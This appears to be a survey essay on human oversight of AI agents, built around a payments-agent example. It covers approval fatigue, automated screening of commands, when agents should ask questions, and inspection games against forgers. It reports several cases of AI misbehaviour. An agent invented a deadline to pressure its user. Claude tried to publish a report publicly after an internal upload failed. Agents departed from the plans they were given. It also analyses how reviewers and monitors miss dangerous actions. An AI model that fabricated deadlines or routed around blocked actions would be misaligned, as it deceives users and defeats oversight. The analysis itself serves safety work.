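| Qwen-3B, harmful revisions | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
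| Llama-3-8B, harmful revisions | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

In the second row, VRR-Stop averaged 0.72 revisions per problem and avoided a collapse, but its lead over making no revisions was small enough to be chance. The checker did not reliably prevent harmful revisions. In that setting, revisions turned a correct plan into a wrong one on 55% of problems, and the checker's majority vote accepted 24% of these revisions.

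VRR-Stop failed with Llama because the checker barely distinguished sound plans from faulty ones, accepting sound plans only three percentage points more often. Its verdicts carried so little information that the method estimated the checker rejected 8% of sound plans, when it actually rejected 61%. The agent therefore took rejections as strong evidence of a fault and kept revising plans that were already right. The estimate got worse with more data, falling from 27% with 120 calibration cases to 8% with 300.

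Wu and colleagues recommend first testing the checker on labelled cases and switching to the fallback if it can barely tell sound plans from faulty ones. The fallback keeps the original plan unless a revised one gets at least five more of the eight votes. VRR-Stop also evaluates only one revision ahead, so it may stop too early when a revision followed by another check would be worthwhile.

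## Choosing the moment to ask during a long task

Most of the checks so far come right before a single payment. Many agents work through much longer tasks, and an answer that is worth a lot at the beginning can be worth almost nothing near the end. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, give the example of an agent that spends 30 steps building a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. They put a limit on the value of an answer:

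V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

V(t) is the value of learning the missing fact at time t, and C(t) is the share of the work already committed, meaning it depends on the fact and the agent can't undo it. If 40% of the work is committed, the answer is worth at most 60% of what it was worth at the start. It may be worth less, because fitting the new information to the old work takes effort.

How quickly an answer loses value depends on the question. Which invoice the manager meant affects nearly everything the payments agent does after reading the email, so that answer starts losing value at once. Whether the new bank account is genuine affects only the transfer, so the call to the supplier is worth $644.80 from the moment the email arrives until the agent sends the money. After that, it is worth nothing unless the bank can get the money back.

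### How quickly answers lose their value

Gulati and colleagues removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks: the goal, an input (such as where to find the data), a constraint or some background. They then sent the missing fact without waiting for the agent to ask, in messages such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model had needed with full instructions. Four models made three attempts at each combination, for a total of more than 6,000 runs.

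The clearest results come from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short tasks that agents carry out with software tools. The figures are the shares of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| When the agent learned the missing fact | Goal | Input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the task | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
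| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Learning the goal early nearly doubled the success rate, but the gain was gone by 70% of the way through the task. Learning a missing input helped until about halfway, though the gain was already small after 10%. Agents could partly make up for a missing input by exploring. For example, when a task didn't say which table held the customer records, they looked through the database until they found it.

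The data hardly support the stronger claim in the paper's summary that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. The largest drop in the table, from 0.33 to 0.25, amounts to about two cases out of 28. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair real software, late answers still helped a lot. Agents that learned the goal after 90% of the task had a success rate of 0.71, compared with 0.46 for those that never learned it. This is probably because an agent can rewrite code, so little of its early work is committed in the formula's sense. But agents wasted more actions when the answer came late, 10.4 compared with 0.7 when it came early. On the third benchmark, a simulated office, agents failed most tasks even with full instructions, so the timing of the goal made no visible difference.

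The researchers also ran 300 simulated-office sessions in which the agent could ask questions itself. In its instructions, they warned the agent that critical information might be missing and told it to ask for that information.

| Model | Sessions in which it asked | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

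If clarifying the goal loses its value as quickly in office work as it did on MCP-Atlas, both models that asked questions did so far too late for a question about the goal to help. All three companies have since released newer models, which may time their questions better. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but succeeded in only 3% of sessions, compared with Claude's 11%, though the two models differ in many other ways.

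### Settle the goal first and confirm last

The payments agent could time its questions like this:

1. Before doing anything else, it makes sure it knows what the manager wants. If two open invoices match the email, it asks which one.
2. It looks up whatever the records can settle, and sends any remaining questions before it starts work that depends on them.
3. It does everything it can take back, such as drafting the payment and the entry in the accounts.
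4. Right before it sends the money, it asks for approval of the exact amount and account.

The approval comes last because the agent doesn't know every detail of the payment until then, and because the facts have less time to change before the agent pays. The agent may also forget conditions attached to an early approval, as probably happened with Yue's instruction to wait.

Consulting the user well at the start of a task does not replace consulting them later. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11,200 simulated negotiations over things like the price of a car. Agents that could consult a simulated user throughout earned 13.7% more than agents that had only a written description of the user's preferences. The gain was 7.0% when the user took part in the opening consultation and then left everything to the agent. There was no gain when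 the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you".

Replies take time, so it can make sense to send some questions before the agent needs the answers. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that is buying something for a manager and doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time. In each period the agent can either search the records of earlier orders, which may contain the answer, or do other work. It can do either while a question waits for the manager.

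In one example, each period of delay costs 1, sending a question costs 1, answering it costs 1 and a search costs 0.1. The manager is available in half of all periods, and the records contain the answer half the time. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, but an agent with one period of other work left should ask at once. If the manager is available, the agent works while it gets the answer. If the manager is unavailable, the agent searches the records and withdraws the question if it finds the answer. This cuts the average time to 1.75 periods, from 2.5 when searching first. The total cost only falls from 3.60 to 3.55, because the manager has to answer 75% of the time instead of 50%.

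For the $40,000 payment, the agent should therefore call the supplier as soon as it sees that the new account isn't on file. It can prepare the payment while it waits for a call back, and still wait until the end to ask for the manager's approval.

Timing gets harder when several agents need the same person. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reports that the heaviest users at OpenAI run about 71 hours of agent work a day, so they must have several agents running at once. Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score based on each task alone can always identify which question to answer first. In their example, an urgent task should go ahead of a less urgent one. But if a third task arrives that only the person can settle, the urgent task should wait, because its agent will probably find the answer in the records and the person will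 be free for the third task.

### Approving a plan or approving each step

Many coding agents can write a plan and wait for approval before they start. A misunderstood goal is easiest to correct at this point, because the agent hasn't committed to anything yet. But the plan may leave out details that the agent fills in later. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single command. For example, a manager could approve a sensible plan to "pay invoice 2216 to the supplier's new account" without seeing the account number.

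He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, compared the two kinds of involvement. They had 248 people carry out everyday tasks, such as payments and travel bookings, with an agent based on GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each step, some could do both and some could do neither. Three of the six tasks show how much the result depended on where the error was:

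| Task | Neither | Edit the plan | Correct the steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan put two actions into one step | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| The plan was right, but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| The plan was right and the agent usually followed it | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |

The figures show the share of results that were correct. Editing the plan helped a little when the plan was faulty, and correcting the steps helped when the agent made a bad choice while carrying out a good plan. In the last row, people who edited a good plan made it worse. Across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement reliably improved the results. A newer agent would make fewer of these mistakes, but a sound plan would still not prevent wrong details. He and colleagues found that about a third of the results were wrong even when the plan was perfect, and that nearly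 half of those failures came from a wrong value in an action, such as a date or an amount.

People also tend to read plans quickly. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *Waypoint*, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often expecting to inspect or undo the result later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. That is reasonable for code, but nobody can undo a transfer to a thief after inspecting it.

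Plans can also hide the assumptions that matter most. One interviewee described a plan that relied on an impossible connection between systems. A network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki ruled it out. Felder and colleagues built a review tool that lists a plan's assumptions and decisions so that developers can challenge each one. The 16 developers who tried it felt more in control than with the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex, but they took longer to review plans. The researchers also cite an earlier analysis of 16,991 agent runs, in which agents often departed from the plans they had been given. Approving a plan therefore shouldn't count as approving whatever the agent does next.

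Asking for approval of every step would solve this in theory, but it would bring back approval fatigue, and Claude Code users already reject single actions far less often than plans. It makes more sense to use both plan and action approvals sparingly. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends showing the plan before any important work begins, then asking for confirmation only when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. The payments agent would therefore show its plan once and ask for confirmation once, before the transfer.

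### When nobody answers

An agent that stops to ask a question during a long task may wait all night for an answer. In July 2026, Claude Code briefly dealt with this by letting the agent choose for itself if nobody replied within 60 seconds. In *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026), a developer describes being asked to choose between several approaches, pausing to think, and then finding that the agent had already picked one and started work.

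Thariq, the Anthropic engineer who made the change, said in an online discussion that unanswered questions had been holding up long jobs. One user agreed, having left a project that should have run for hours and returned to find that it had stopped early on to ask a question. But Thariq apologised and said the feature should have been optional from the start, as it now is. He hadn't designed the questions as a safety gate, though he realised that some users had come to treat them as one. Cursor, another coding tool, seems to have had a similar problem. In the report *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, a user complains that the agent cannot tell an unanswered question from one the user chose to skip.

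An unanswered call does not count as approval, and it usually provides almost no evidence either way. If the supplier is equally likely to miss the call whether or not the account is genuine, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance of a bad instruction stays at 5%. The agent should then do whatever was best before it called, which means refusing to pay the $40,000 bill but paying a $5,000 one.

An instruction may even be more likely to be bad if the manager doesn't answer, for example if fraudsters write when they know the manager is away. If bad instructions go unanswered twice as often as good ones, the largest bill worth paying without an answer falls from $15,200 to $7,600.

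The agent also needs a deadline for getting an answer. Suppose each day of waiting costs $100. An answer about the $40,000 bill is worth $644.80, so the agent should wait another day if the chance of hearing back that day is above about 16%. An answer about the $5,000 bill is worth only about $222, so the chance has to be above 45%. A reply usually becomes less likely the longer the agent has waited, so a company that knows how quickly its suppliers call back can use these figures to set the deadline as a fixed number of days.

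It is dishonest for an agent to give its user a deadline without a reason. In one negotiation that Pan and colleagues studied, an agent told its user that it would finalise the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit.

If no one answers by the deadline, the question should stay open. *AutoSwarm* (2026), a system for running groups of agents, records the agent's question and does not treat the lack of an answer as acceptance. It passes the question to the agent's superior while unrelated work continues. The payments agent could hold the transfer, ask the manager's deputy, and move on to the next invoice.

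An agent can also act on a provisional answer. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes a system for building software in which supervised runs soon stopped at decisions that only a person could make. In unsupervised runs, a stand-in answers these questions unless its confidence is below 0.6. The person later accepts or rejects each answer, and the agents must undo any work that relied on a rejected one. Because this approach depends on being able to undo work, it suits code but not the $40,000 payment.

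Some designers decide in advance what an unattended agent may do. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session that began after the user had been away for 30 minutes. The agent could inspect things, write reports, build tools and do reversible maintenance, but not publish, make payments or make destructive changes. *KAPPA* (2026), a system that checks proofs in statistics papers, allows only a fixed list of scripts. It stops if it finds that it has refused commands the agents needed, so that an overly strict list doesn't spoil a night's work unnoticed.

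Claude Code now offers a similar choice. Anthropic (2026) added a setting in November that denies any action that would otherwise wait for permission and lets the agent continue with the rest of the task. This treats a missing answer as a refusal, which is the safer default for irreversible actions, but the agent may then look for another way to do what was denied. Anthropic describes a case in its own offices where an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. If no one is available to answer, the agent should leave the report unpublished until someone is.

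## Counting the cost of interrupting people

In the payment example, a call to the supplier costs $10, but a request for the finance manager's approval has had no price so far. Such a request can cost the company in five ways:

- Time: the manager has to read the request and answer it.
- Delay: the payment waits for the answer.
- Lost concentration: the manager needs a while to get back into other work.
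- Annoyance: people dislike interruptions, and an annoyed manager may switch the requests off.
- Lost care: after each request, the manager is a little less likely to read the next one properly.

Lost care is the easiest to overlook, because it does no visible harm until a later request turns out to be bad.

### Deciding whether an interruption is worth it

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. It estimated the probability that the user wanted this. It did nothing if the probability was below one threshold, opened the calendar if it was above a higher one, and asked if it was in between. Pauker and Kassirer's rule for doctors has the same form, but Horvitz added that the thresholds should depend on what the user is paying attention to.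 An unwanted offer does more harm when someone is concentrating on other work, so the program should then be more certain before it acts.

For alerts about new messages, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999), give this rule:

net value of an alert = loss avoided by telling the person now − cost of interrupting them

The amount an immediate alert saves depends on when the person would have looked anyway. Suppose a day's delay to a payment costs $100, or about $4.17 an hour, and the manager will next open the list of waiting approvals in three hours. An immediate alert then saves about $12.50. The agent should send it if the interruption costs less than that, and otherwise leave the request on the list.

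In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), Horvitz and Apacible asked people how much they would pay to avoid an interruption in different states of attention. Their software then estimated a person's current state from the calendar, computer activity, a microphone and a camera. If the manager would pay $20 to avoid a question while concentrating and $2 otherwise, and there is a 30% chance that the manager is concentrating now, the expected cost of interrupting is 0.3 × $20 + 0.7 × $2, or $7.40. That is less than $12.50, so the agent should ask at once.

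A single price for an interruption covers time, lost concentration and annoyance together, which is useful because experiments disagree about which matters most. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people, mostly German students, answered emails while a "supervisor" interrupted with questions about every two minutes. Not counting the time spent on the questions, they finished in about 20.5 minutes, compared with 22.8 minutes without interruptions. They made no more errors, but they wrote shorter emails and reported more stress, about 9.3 on a 20-point scale compared with 6.9. A company that timed only the work might conclude from these results that interruptions do no harm. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (Marsh, 2010) reports instead that interruptions made tasks take longer and had no effect on stress.

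The effect of an interruption also depends on the kind of work. *Notification, Disruption, and Memory* (Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz, 2001) found that instant messages were especially disruptive when people were searching quickly through a list. A company that wants to measure lost concentration directly could time how long people take to resume a task after an interruption, as Iqbal and Bailey did in *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption* (2006).

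### How people respond to repeated warnings

People were clicking through security warnings long before they had AI agents. Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), recorded what users did after more than 25 million browser warnings. The table shows how often they continued anyway, with the figure for Chrome's secure-connection warnings taken from WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (2013):

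| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware or phishing | About 10% | About 25% |
| Problem with a secure connection | About 33% | 70% |

Akhawe and Felt concluded that warnings can work. The large difference between browsers suggests that how users respond depends on the warning as well as the person. They also pointed out that a clickthrough rate of 70% could mean either that users ignore valid warnings or that the browser shows too many invalid ones.

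Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of plans. People evidently object when they have something to judge, although many who reject a plan probably just want a different approach.

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped 13.6% of the clearly dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89%. The published figures also reveal how far the two overlapped:

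| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to auto mode's. Putting a reviewer like these testers behind auto mode would therefore have added only about half a percentage point to the share of commands stopped.

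The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have approved prompts quickly from the start.

There are other reasons for caution. Besides having no code of their own at risk, the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Anthropic was also testing its own product, on the kind of command the product is meant to block.

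Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Outside evidence points the same way, though less clearly. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. The number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from people's earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of code written by humans in the same projects fell during the study, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The study could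 not rule out that the agents' code had improved, which would make approving more of it reasonable.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of developers in which 33.6% of 107 respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. But 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. That is hard to reconcile with the behaviour of Anthropic's testers, unless developers are much more careful with their own code or overestimate how careful they are.

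### The price of lost care

Anthropic's figures make it possible to put a rough price on approval fatigue. If 50 prompts lower the catch rate from 17% to 5%, each prompt lowers it by an average of 0.24 percentage points. The cost of a needless prompt, beyond the time it takes, is then:

cost of lost care = fall in the catch rate × expected loss still to be reviewed

Suppose one more payment like the $40,000 one will reach the manager later in the day, with an expected loss of $2,000 if the agent pays it. A needless prompt now adds an expected loss of 0.0024 × $2,000, or $4.80. With the $7.40 for the interruption itself, the total is $12.20, before any cost of delay.

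The cost of a needless prompt depends on how many risky requests the manager has yet to review that day, because the prompt makes the manager less careful with them. With ten such payments still to come, that lost care costs $48, and after the last risky request it costs nothing. An agent with several requests for the manager should therefore send the riskiest first, unless another is more urgent.

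A prompt is worth sending only if the reviewer is likely enough to catch a bad instruction. Suppose a prompt costs $12.20 and the agent would otherwise go ahead with the action. At a catch rate of 17%, the prompt pays for itself only if the action's expected loss is at least $72. If the instruction has a 5% chance of being bad, that corresponds to a payment of at least about $1,400. At a catch rate of 5%, the expected loss has to be at least $244, which corresponds to a payment of about $4,900.

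The calculation assumes that care declines in a straight line, although Anthropic gives only two data points. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) offers some support, since it found a roughly straight trend in approval rates for reviews of AI-written code. But approval rates can rise without reviewers catching fewer problems. If people instead stay alert for 30 prompts and then stop reading, the first few prompts cost almost nothing and the later ones cost far more than $4.80. Anthropic's figures also cover only single sessions, so they don't show whether care recovers overnight.

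Agents have little incentive to count the burden of interrupting people, because most of it may fall on someone else's requests. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* describes every needless prompt as a negative externality, meaning it harms others who need the same person's attention. If a calendar assistant sends a manager 50 trivial questions, the manager will review the payments agent's requests less carefully. A company could send all its agents' questions through one queue and set a higher bar for asking when the total potential loss still to be reviewed there is larger.

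Annoyance can cost even more if it makes the manager turn approvals off. If approvals save the company $20,000 a year, and each needless request has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the manager turn them off for a year, that risk alone has an expected cost of $20 per needless request.

### When more review makes an agent less safe

If reviewers run out of attention, sending them every action may let through more dangerous actions than sending only some. Turan (2026) explored this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with a coding agent's 125 possible actions, 83 of which he had labelled as needing approval or blocking. Fixed rules scored the risk of the clear cases, and a language model scored the others. Actions that scored above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest were allowed without review.

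The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. Turan tried different thresholds and found the safest share of actions to send to the reviewer:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the reviewer sees everything |
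|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending too small a share of actions for review lets dangerous ones go ahead unchecked, but sending too large a share uses up the reviewer's attention on harmless actions before some of the dangerous ones arrive.

A simpler case shows what the result depends on. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions in random order, ten of them dangerous, and the reviewer has Turan's fatigue curve with a capacity of 25:

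| Actions the reviewer sees | Dangerous actions among them | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 10 | 5.6 |
| 40 chosen by a good risk score | 9 | 8.5 |
| 40 chosen at random | 4 | 3.8 |

Cutting the number of reviews helps only if the software can tell which actions to leave out. If it leaves them out at random, the reviewer is fresher but sees too few of the dangerous actions. Kodathala and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they simulated fatigue in their own system. The ranking of the policies they compared depended on how much fatigue they assumed, and fewer prompts helped only if the ones that mattered were kept.

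Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the safest share of 64% or 72% is not a target for a real company. The curve's catch rates are also very high. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, less than Turan's reviewer catches when exhausted. If the catch rate in the simpler case instead started at 17%, fell steadily to 5% over 50 reviews and stayed there, the reviewer would catch 0.8 of the ten dangerous actions when reviewing every action and 1.1 with the good risk score. Reducing fatigue therefore helps little when reviewers miss most dangerous actions from the start.

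The paper also reports that its reviewers, which were language models, agreed only moderately about which actions were risky. Their agreement score was 0.52, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The models played three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one who cared about strict compliance. The pragmatic model called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. The score therefore shows how much the roles changed the models' answers, and a study of people could find more or less disagreement.

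Turan excludes cases such as bank fraud, where the correct answer eventually becomes known. He argues that in such cases one should test both the person and the software against those answers and use whichever predicts better. A company can often do this for payments, though it may have to wait a long time to collect enough cases of fraud.

### Fewer prompts, grouped approvals and standing rules

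*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent was working. Companies can reduce the burden of these requests in several ways, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared some of them in an experiment.

Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action. A second group saw only the actions that a language model passed on. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

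| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The screening model referred all seven unrequested actions to a person, so a person had approved each one that went ahead in that group. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 saved time but did not make people more careful. A session this short may not have been tiring enough for fewer prompts to help.

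Standing rules did worst, mainly because people put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions those rules sent back to them. The result might be different with real money at stake, and some participants may have been happy for the agent to call the airport without being told to. Yan also added people to this group after the random assignment had ended. Still, the experiment gives little support to the idea that people protect themselves better by writing their own rules.

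Standing permissions work best when they are narrow and leave nothing to decide later. The company could let the payments agent pay up to $500 per invoice to accounts it has paid before, with a weekly limit on the total. Without that limit, an attacker could split a large payment into small ones. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, splitting always worked without a limit on the total and never worked with one.

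People often write much broader rules on their own. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. By Anthropic's count, 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed a programming language such as Python, through which an agent can run almost anything. Auto mode ignores rules this broad. Wang, Li and Tian add that permissions tend to grow with every click on "always allow" and nothing shrinks them again. Giving permissions an expiry date would fix this.

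Software could also derive the rules from a person's past approvals, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure. A system that learned from Anthropic's testers would infer that they were willing to run dangerous commands.

An agent that groups its approval requests interrupts people less often, and they still make every decision. In the formula of Horvitz and colleagues, the value of an alert about several messages is the sum of their separate values, while its cost depends on how much information it contains. If interrupting a manager costs $5 and reading each payment costs another $1, five separate requests cost $30 and one request with all five payments costs $10. The saving disappears if payments become late while they wait, or if the manager approves the whole list without reading it. The list should therefore put unusual payments first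 and require a separate answer for each.

An agent working on files can finish its work before anyone reviews it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as before, with fewer interruptions. In 11 other tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. The payments agent could similarly prepare a day's payments for one review, but this protection ends when the money leaves the account.

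Automated screening is the only one of these remedies with evidence that it catches much more than people do. In Anthropic's experiment, it also did equally well at any point in a session. Wang, Li and Tian, writing about products as of April 2026, described screening by risk as confined to research, but it is now the default in Claude Code for most subscribers. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user then has to decide the cases that were hardest for the software, so it helps if they haven't already answered dozens of easy ones.

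### Changes that a person should still review

Although people caught little in the experiment, Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers depend on). Even a poor reviewer can be worth the cost when the stakes are high enough. If an action has an expected loss of $2,000, a reviewer who catches 17% of bad instructions saves $340 on average, and one who catches 5% saves $100. Both amounts are far more than the $12.20 that a prompt costs.

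The benefit of asking is closer to its cost if another check has already removed most of the risk. Once the supplier has confirmed the new account by phone, the expected loss from paying the $40,000 falls to about $107. Asking a manager with the 17% catch rate would save about $18 of that, only slightly more than the cost of asking.

A real manager may do much better than the testers, because the manager knows things that screening software can't look up, such as which invoice the email was about. The agent should therefore ask the manager about the invoice and the amount, and use the phone call to check the account.

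## Dealing with adversaries who know when the agent checks

The payment example has so far used a fixed 5% chance that an instruction is bad, but forgers choose what to send. At 5%, a call isn't worth making for payments below about $531, and a forger who learns this will send invoices below that amount. Suppose forgeries then make up 20% of the orders for $400. An agent that pays them all loses an average of $80 per order, while calling about every order would cost $26.80 per order, including the cost of wrongful refusals.

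Raising the estimate to 20% helps only for a while. The agent starts calling about every $400 order, and the forgers give up. Each call then costs $26, including the risk of refusing a good payment, but stops no forgeries. If the company drops the calls, the forgers come back. Randomised checking avoids this cycle because the agent checks each request with a set probability, so nobody can foresee which ones it will check.

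### The inspection game

Game theorists call this kind of contest an inspection game. One side is tempted to break the rules, and the other has limited means of checking whether it does. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) lists arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion among the applications.

In the payment version, a forger gains G if the company pays and loses F if a check exposes the forgery. F might include a bank account the forger can no longer use and the risk of prosecution, and the example sets it at $3,600. As before, a call exposes 95% of forgeries. To keep the game simple, assume that forgery is the only fault. The average results for a $400 order are then:

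| | Agent calls | Agent pays without calling |
|---|---|---|
| The order is forged | Forger loses $3,400, company loses $30 | Forger gains $400, company loses $400 |
| The order is good | Company loses $26 | Nobody loses anything |

If the agent always calls to check, the forger stays away, so the company would rather skip the call. If the agent never calls, the forger sends the forged order, so the company would rather have the agent call. The only stable solution is for the agent to call at random.

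Write q for the probability that the agent calls. The forgery succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95q, so the forger's average gain is

(1 − 0.95q)G − 0.95qF

This falls to zero when

q = G / (0.95(G + F))

| Payment | Checking probability at which forgery stops paying |
|---|---|
| $400 | 10.5% |
| $1,000 | 23% |
| $15,200 | 85% |
| $40,000 | 97% |
| $68,400 | 100% |

A forger who expects to lose $3,600 if caught is therefore much easier to deter from a $400 theft than from a $40,000 one. Above $68,400, forgery pays even if the agent always calls, because the 5% of forgeries that get past the call bring in more than the others cost. A forged $100,000 order, for example, would gain the forger $1,580 on average. If the agent also called a second, independent person, only 0.25% of forgeries would get through, and the limit would rise to about $1.4 million.

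The agent never needs to check a payment below $531 with a probability higher than 13.5%. A single checking rate of 14% would therefore make forging any of these payments unprofitable, at a cost of about $3.64 per good payment.

### Why the company should commit to a policy

The company can use the same checking probability in two ways, with very different results. In the first, it decides again each week whether calls are worthwhile. A call about a $400 order costs $26 if the order is good and saves $370 if it is forged, so calling is worthwhile only if at least 6.6% of these orders are forged. Forgers can keep sending orders until their share reaches that level. The agent then calls about 10.5% of the time, and the company receives about 70 forged orders for every 1,000 good ones. Its total loss is about $28,100.

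Now suppose the company commits to calling slightly more than 10.5% of the time, whatever happens. Forgers who know this have no reason to send anything. The company makes about 105 calls per 1,000 good orders and loses about $2,700, less than a tenth of what it loses without the commitment.

Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership: the inspector announces a strategy and is bound by it.

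Without commitment, harsher penalties do little to deter forgery. If F doubles to $7,200, the agent needs to call only 5.5% of the time to keep forgers indifferent, but the share of forged orders stays at 6.6% because it depends only on the company's own costs. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which analyses a similar game between an AI that solves problems and its auditor, calls this the "paradox of penalties". In laboratory experiments it cites, people did inspect less when penalties were higher, but offenders responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts. With commitment, doubling the penalty lets the company deter the same forgeries with about half as many calls.

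Committing to a rate of calls is hard because once forgers have given up, the calls find nothing, and a manager looking for savings will want to stop making them. The company can make this easier by fixing the rate in code that the people who process payments cannot change. Random calls may help even without a binding commitment, since *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) proves that random inspection sometimes leaves the party paying for AI work better off even if it cannot commit to the inspection probability.

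The company also has to commit to acting on what it learns. If deterrence works so well that only 0.5% of $400 orders are forged, a failure to confirm raises the chance of forgery to just 19%. Since refusing a good order costs $800 and paying a forged one costs $400, the agent would lose less on average by paying anyway. The call would not deter a forger who knew that. Holding the payment for a second check is a better response than paying or refusing outright.

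### Sharing out a limited number of checks

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) studies a hospital that wants to stop employees from looking at patients' records without good reason. The hospital can audit only some accesses. It announces how likely it is to audit each kind and how severe the punishment will be, and the employee then chooses the most rewarding violation.

The paper gives two reasons for assuming that the employee knows the policy. First, the hospital does better by committing to a policy than it would in any equilibrium without commitment. Second, a security measure should still work when outsiders know how it operates.

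Suppose the payments company receives equal numbers of new-account orders for $100, $300 and $500, and can afford to check only 5% of them overall. It would need about 7.9% to deter every forgery. The table compares an equal rate for all three with rates chosen to minimise the most a forger can gain:

| Payment | Equal rate | Forger's average gain | Targeted rate | Forger's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
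| $100 | 5% | −$76 | 0% | $100 |
| $300 | 5% | $115 | 5.1% | $113 |
| $500 | 5% | $305 | 9.9% | $113 |

The targeted rates cut the forger's best result from $305 to $113 with the same number of calls. They leave the $100 orders unchecked because forging one still earns less than forging a larger one. The best policies in Blocki and colleagues' model have the same pattern.

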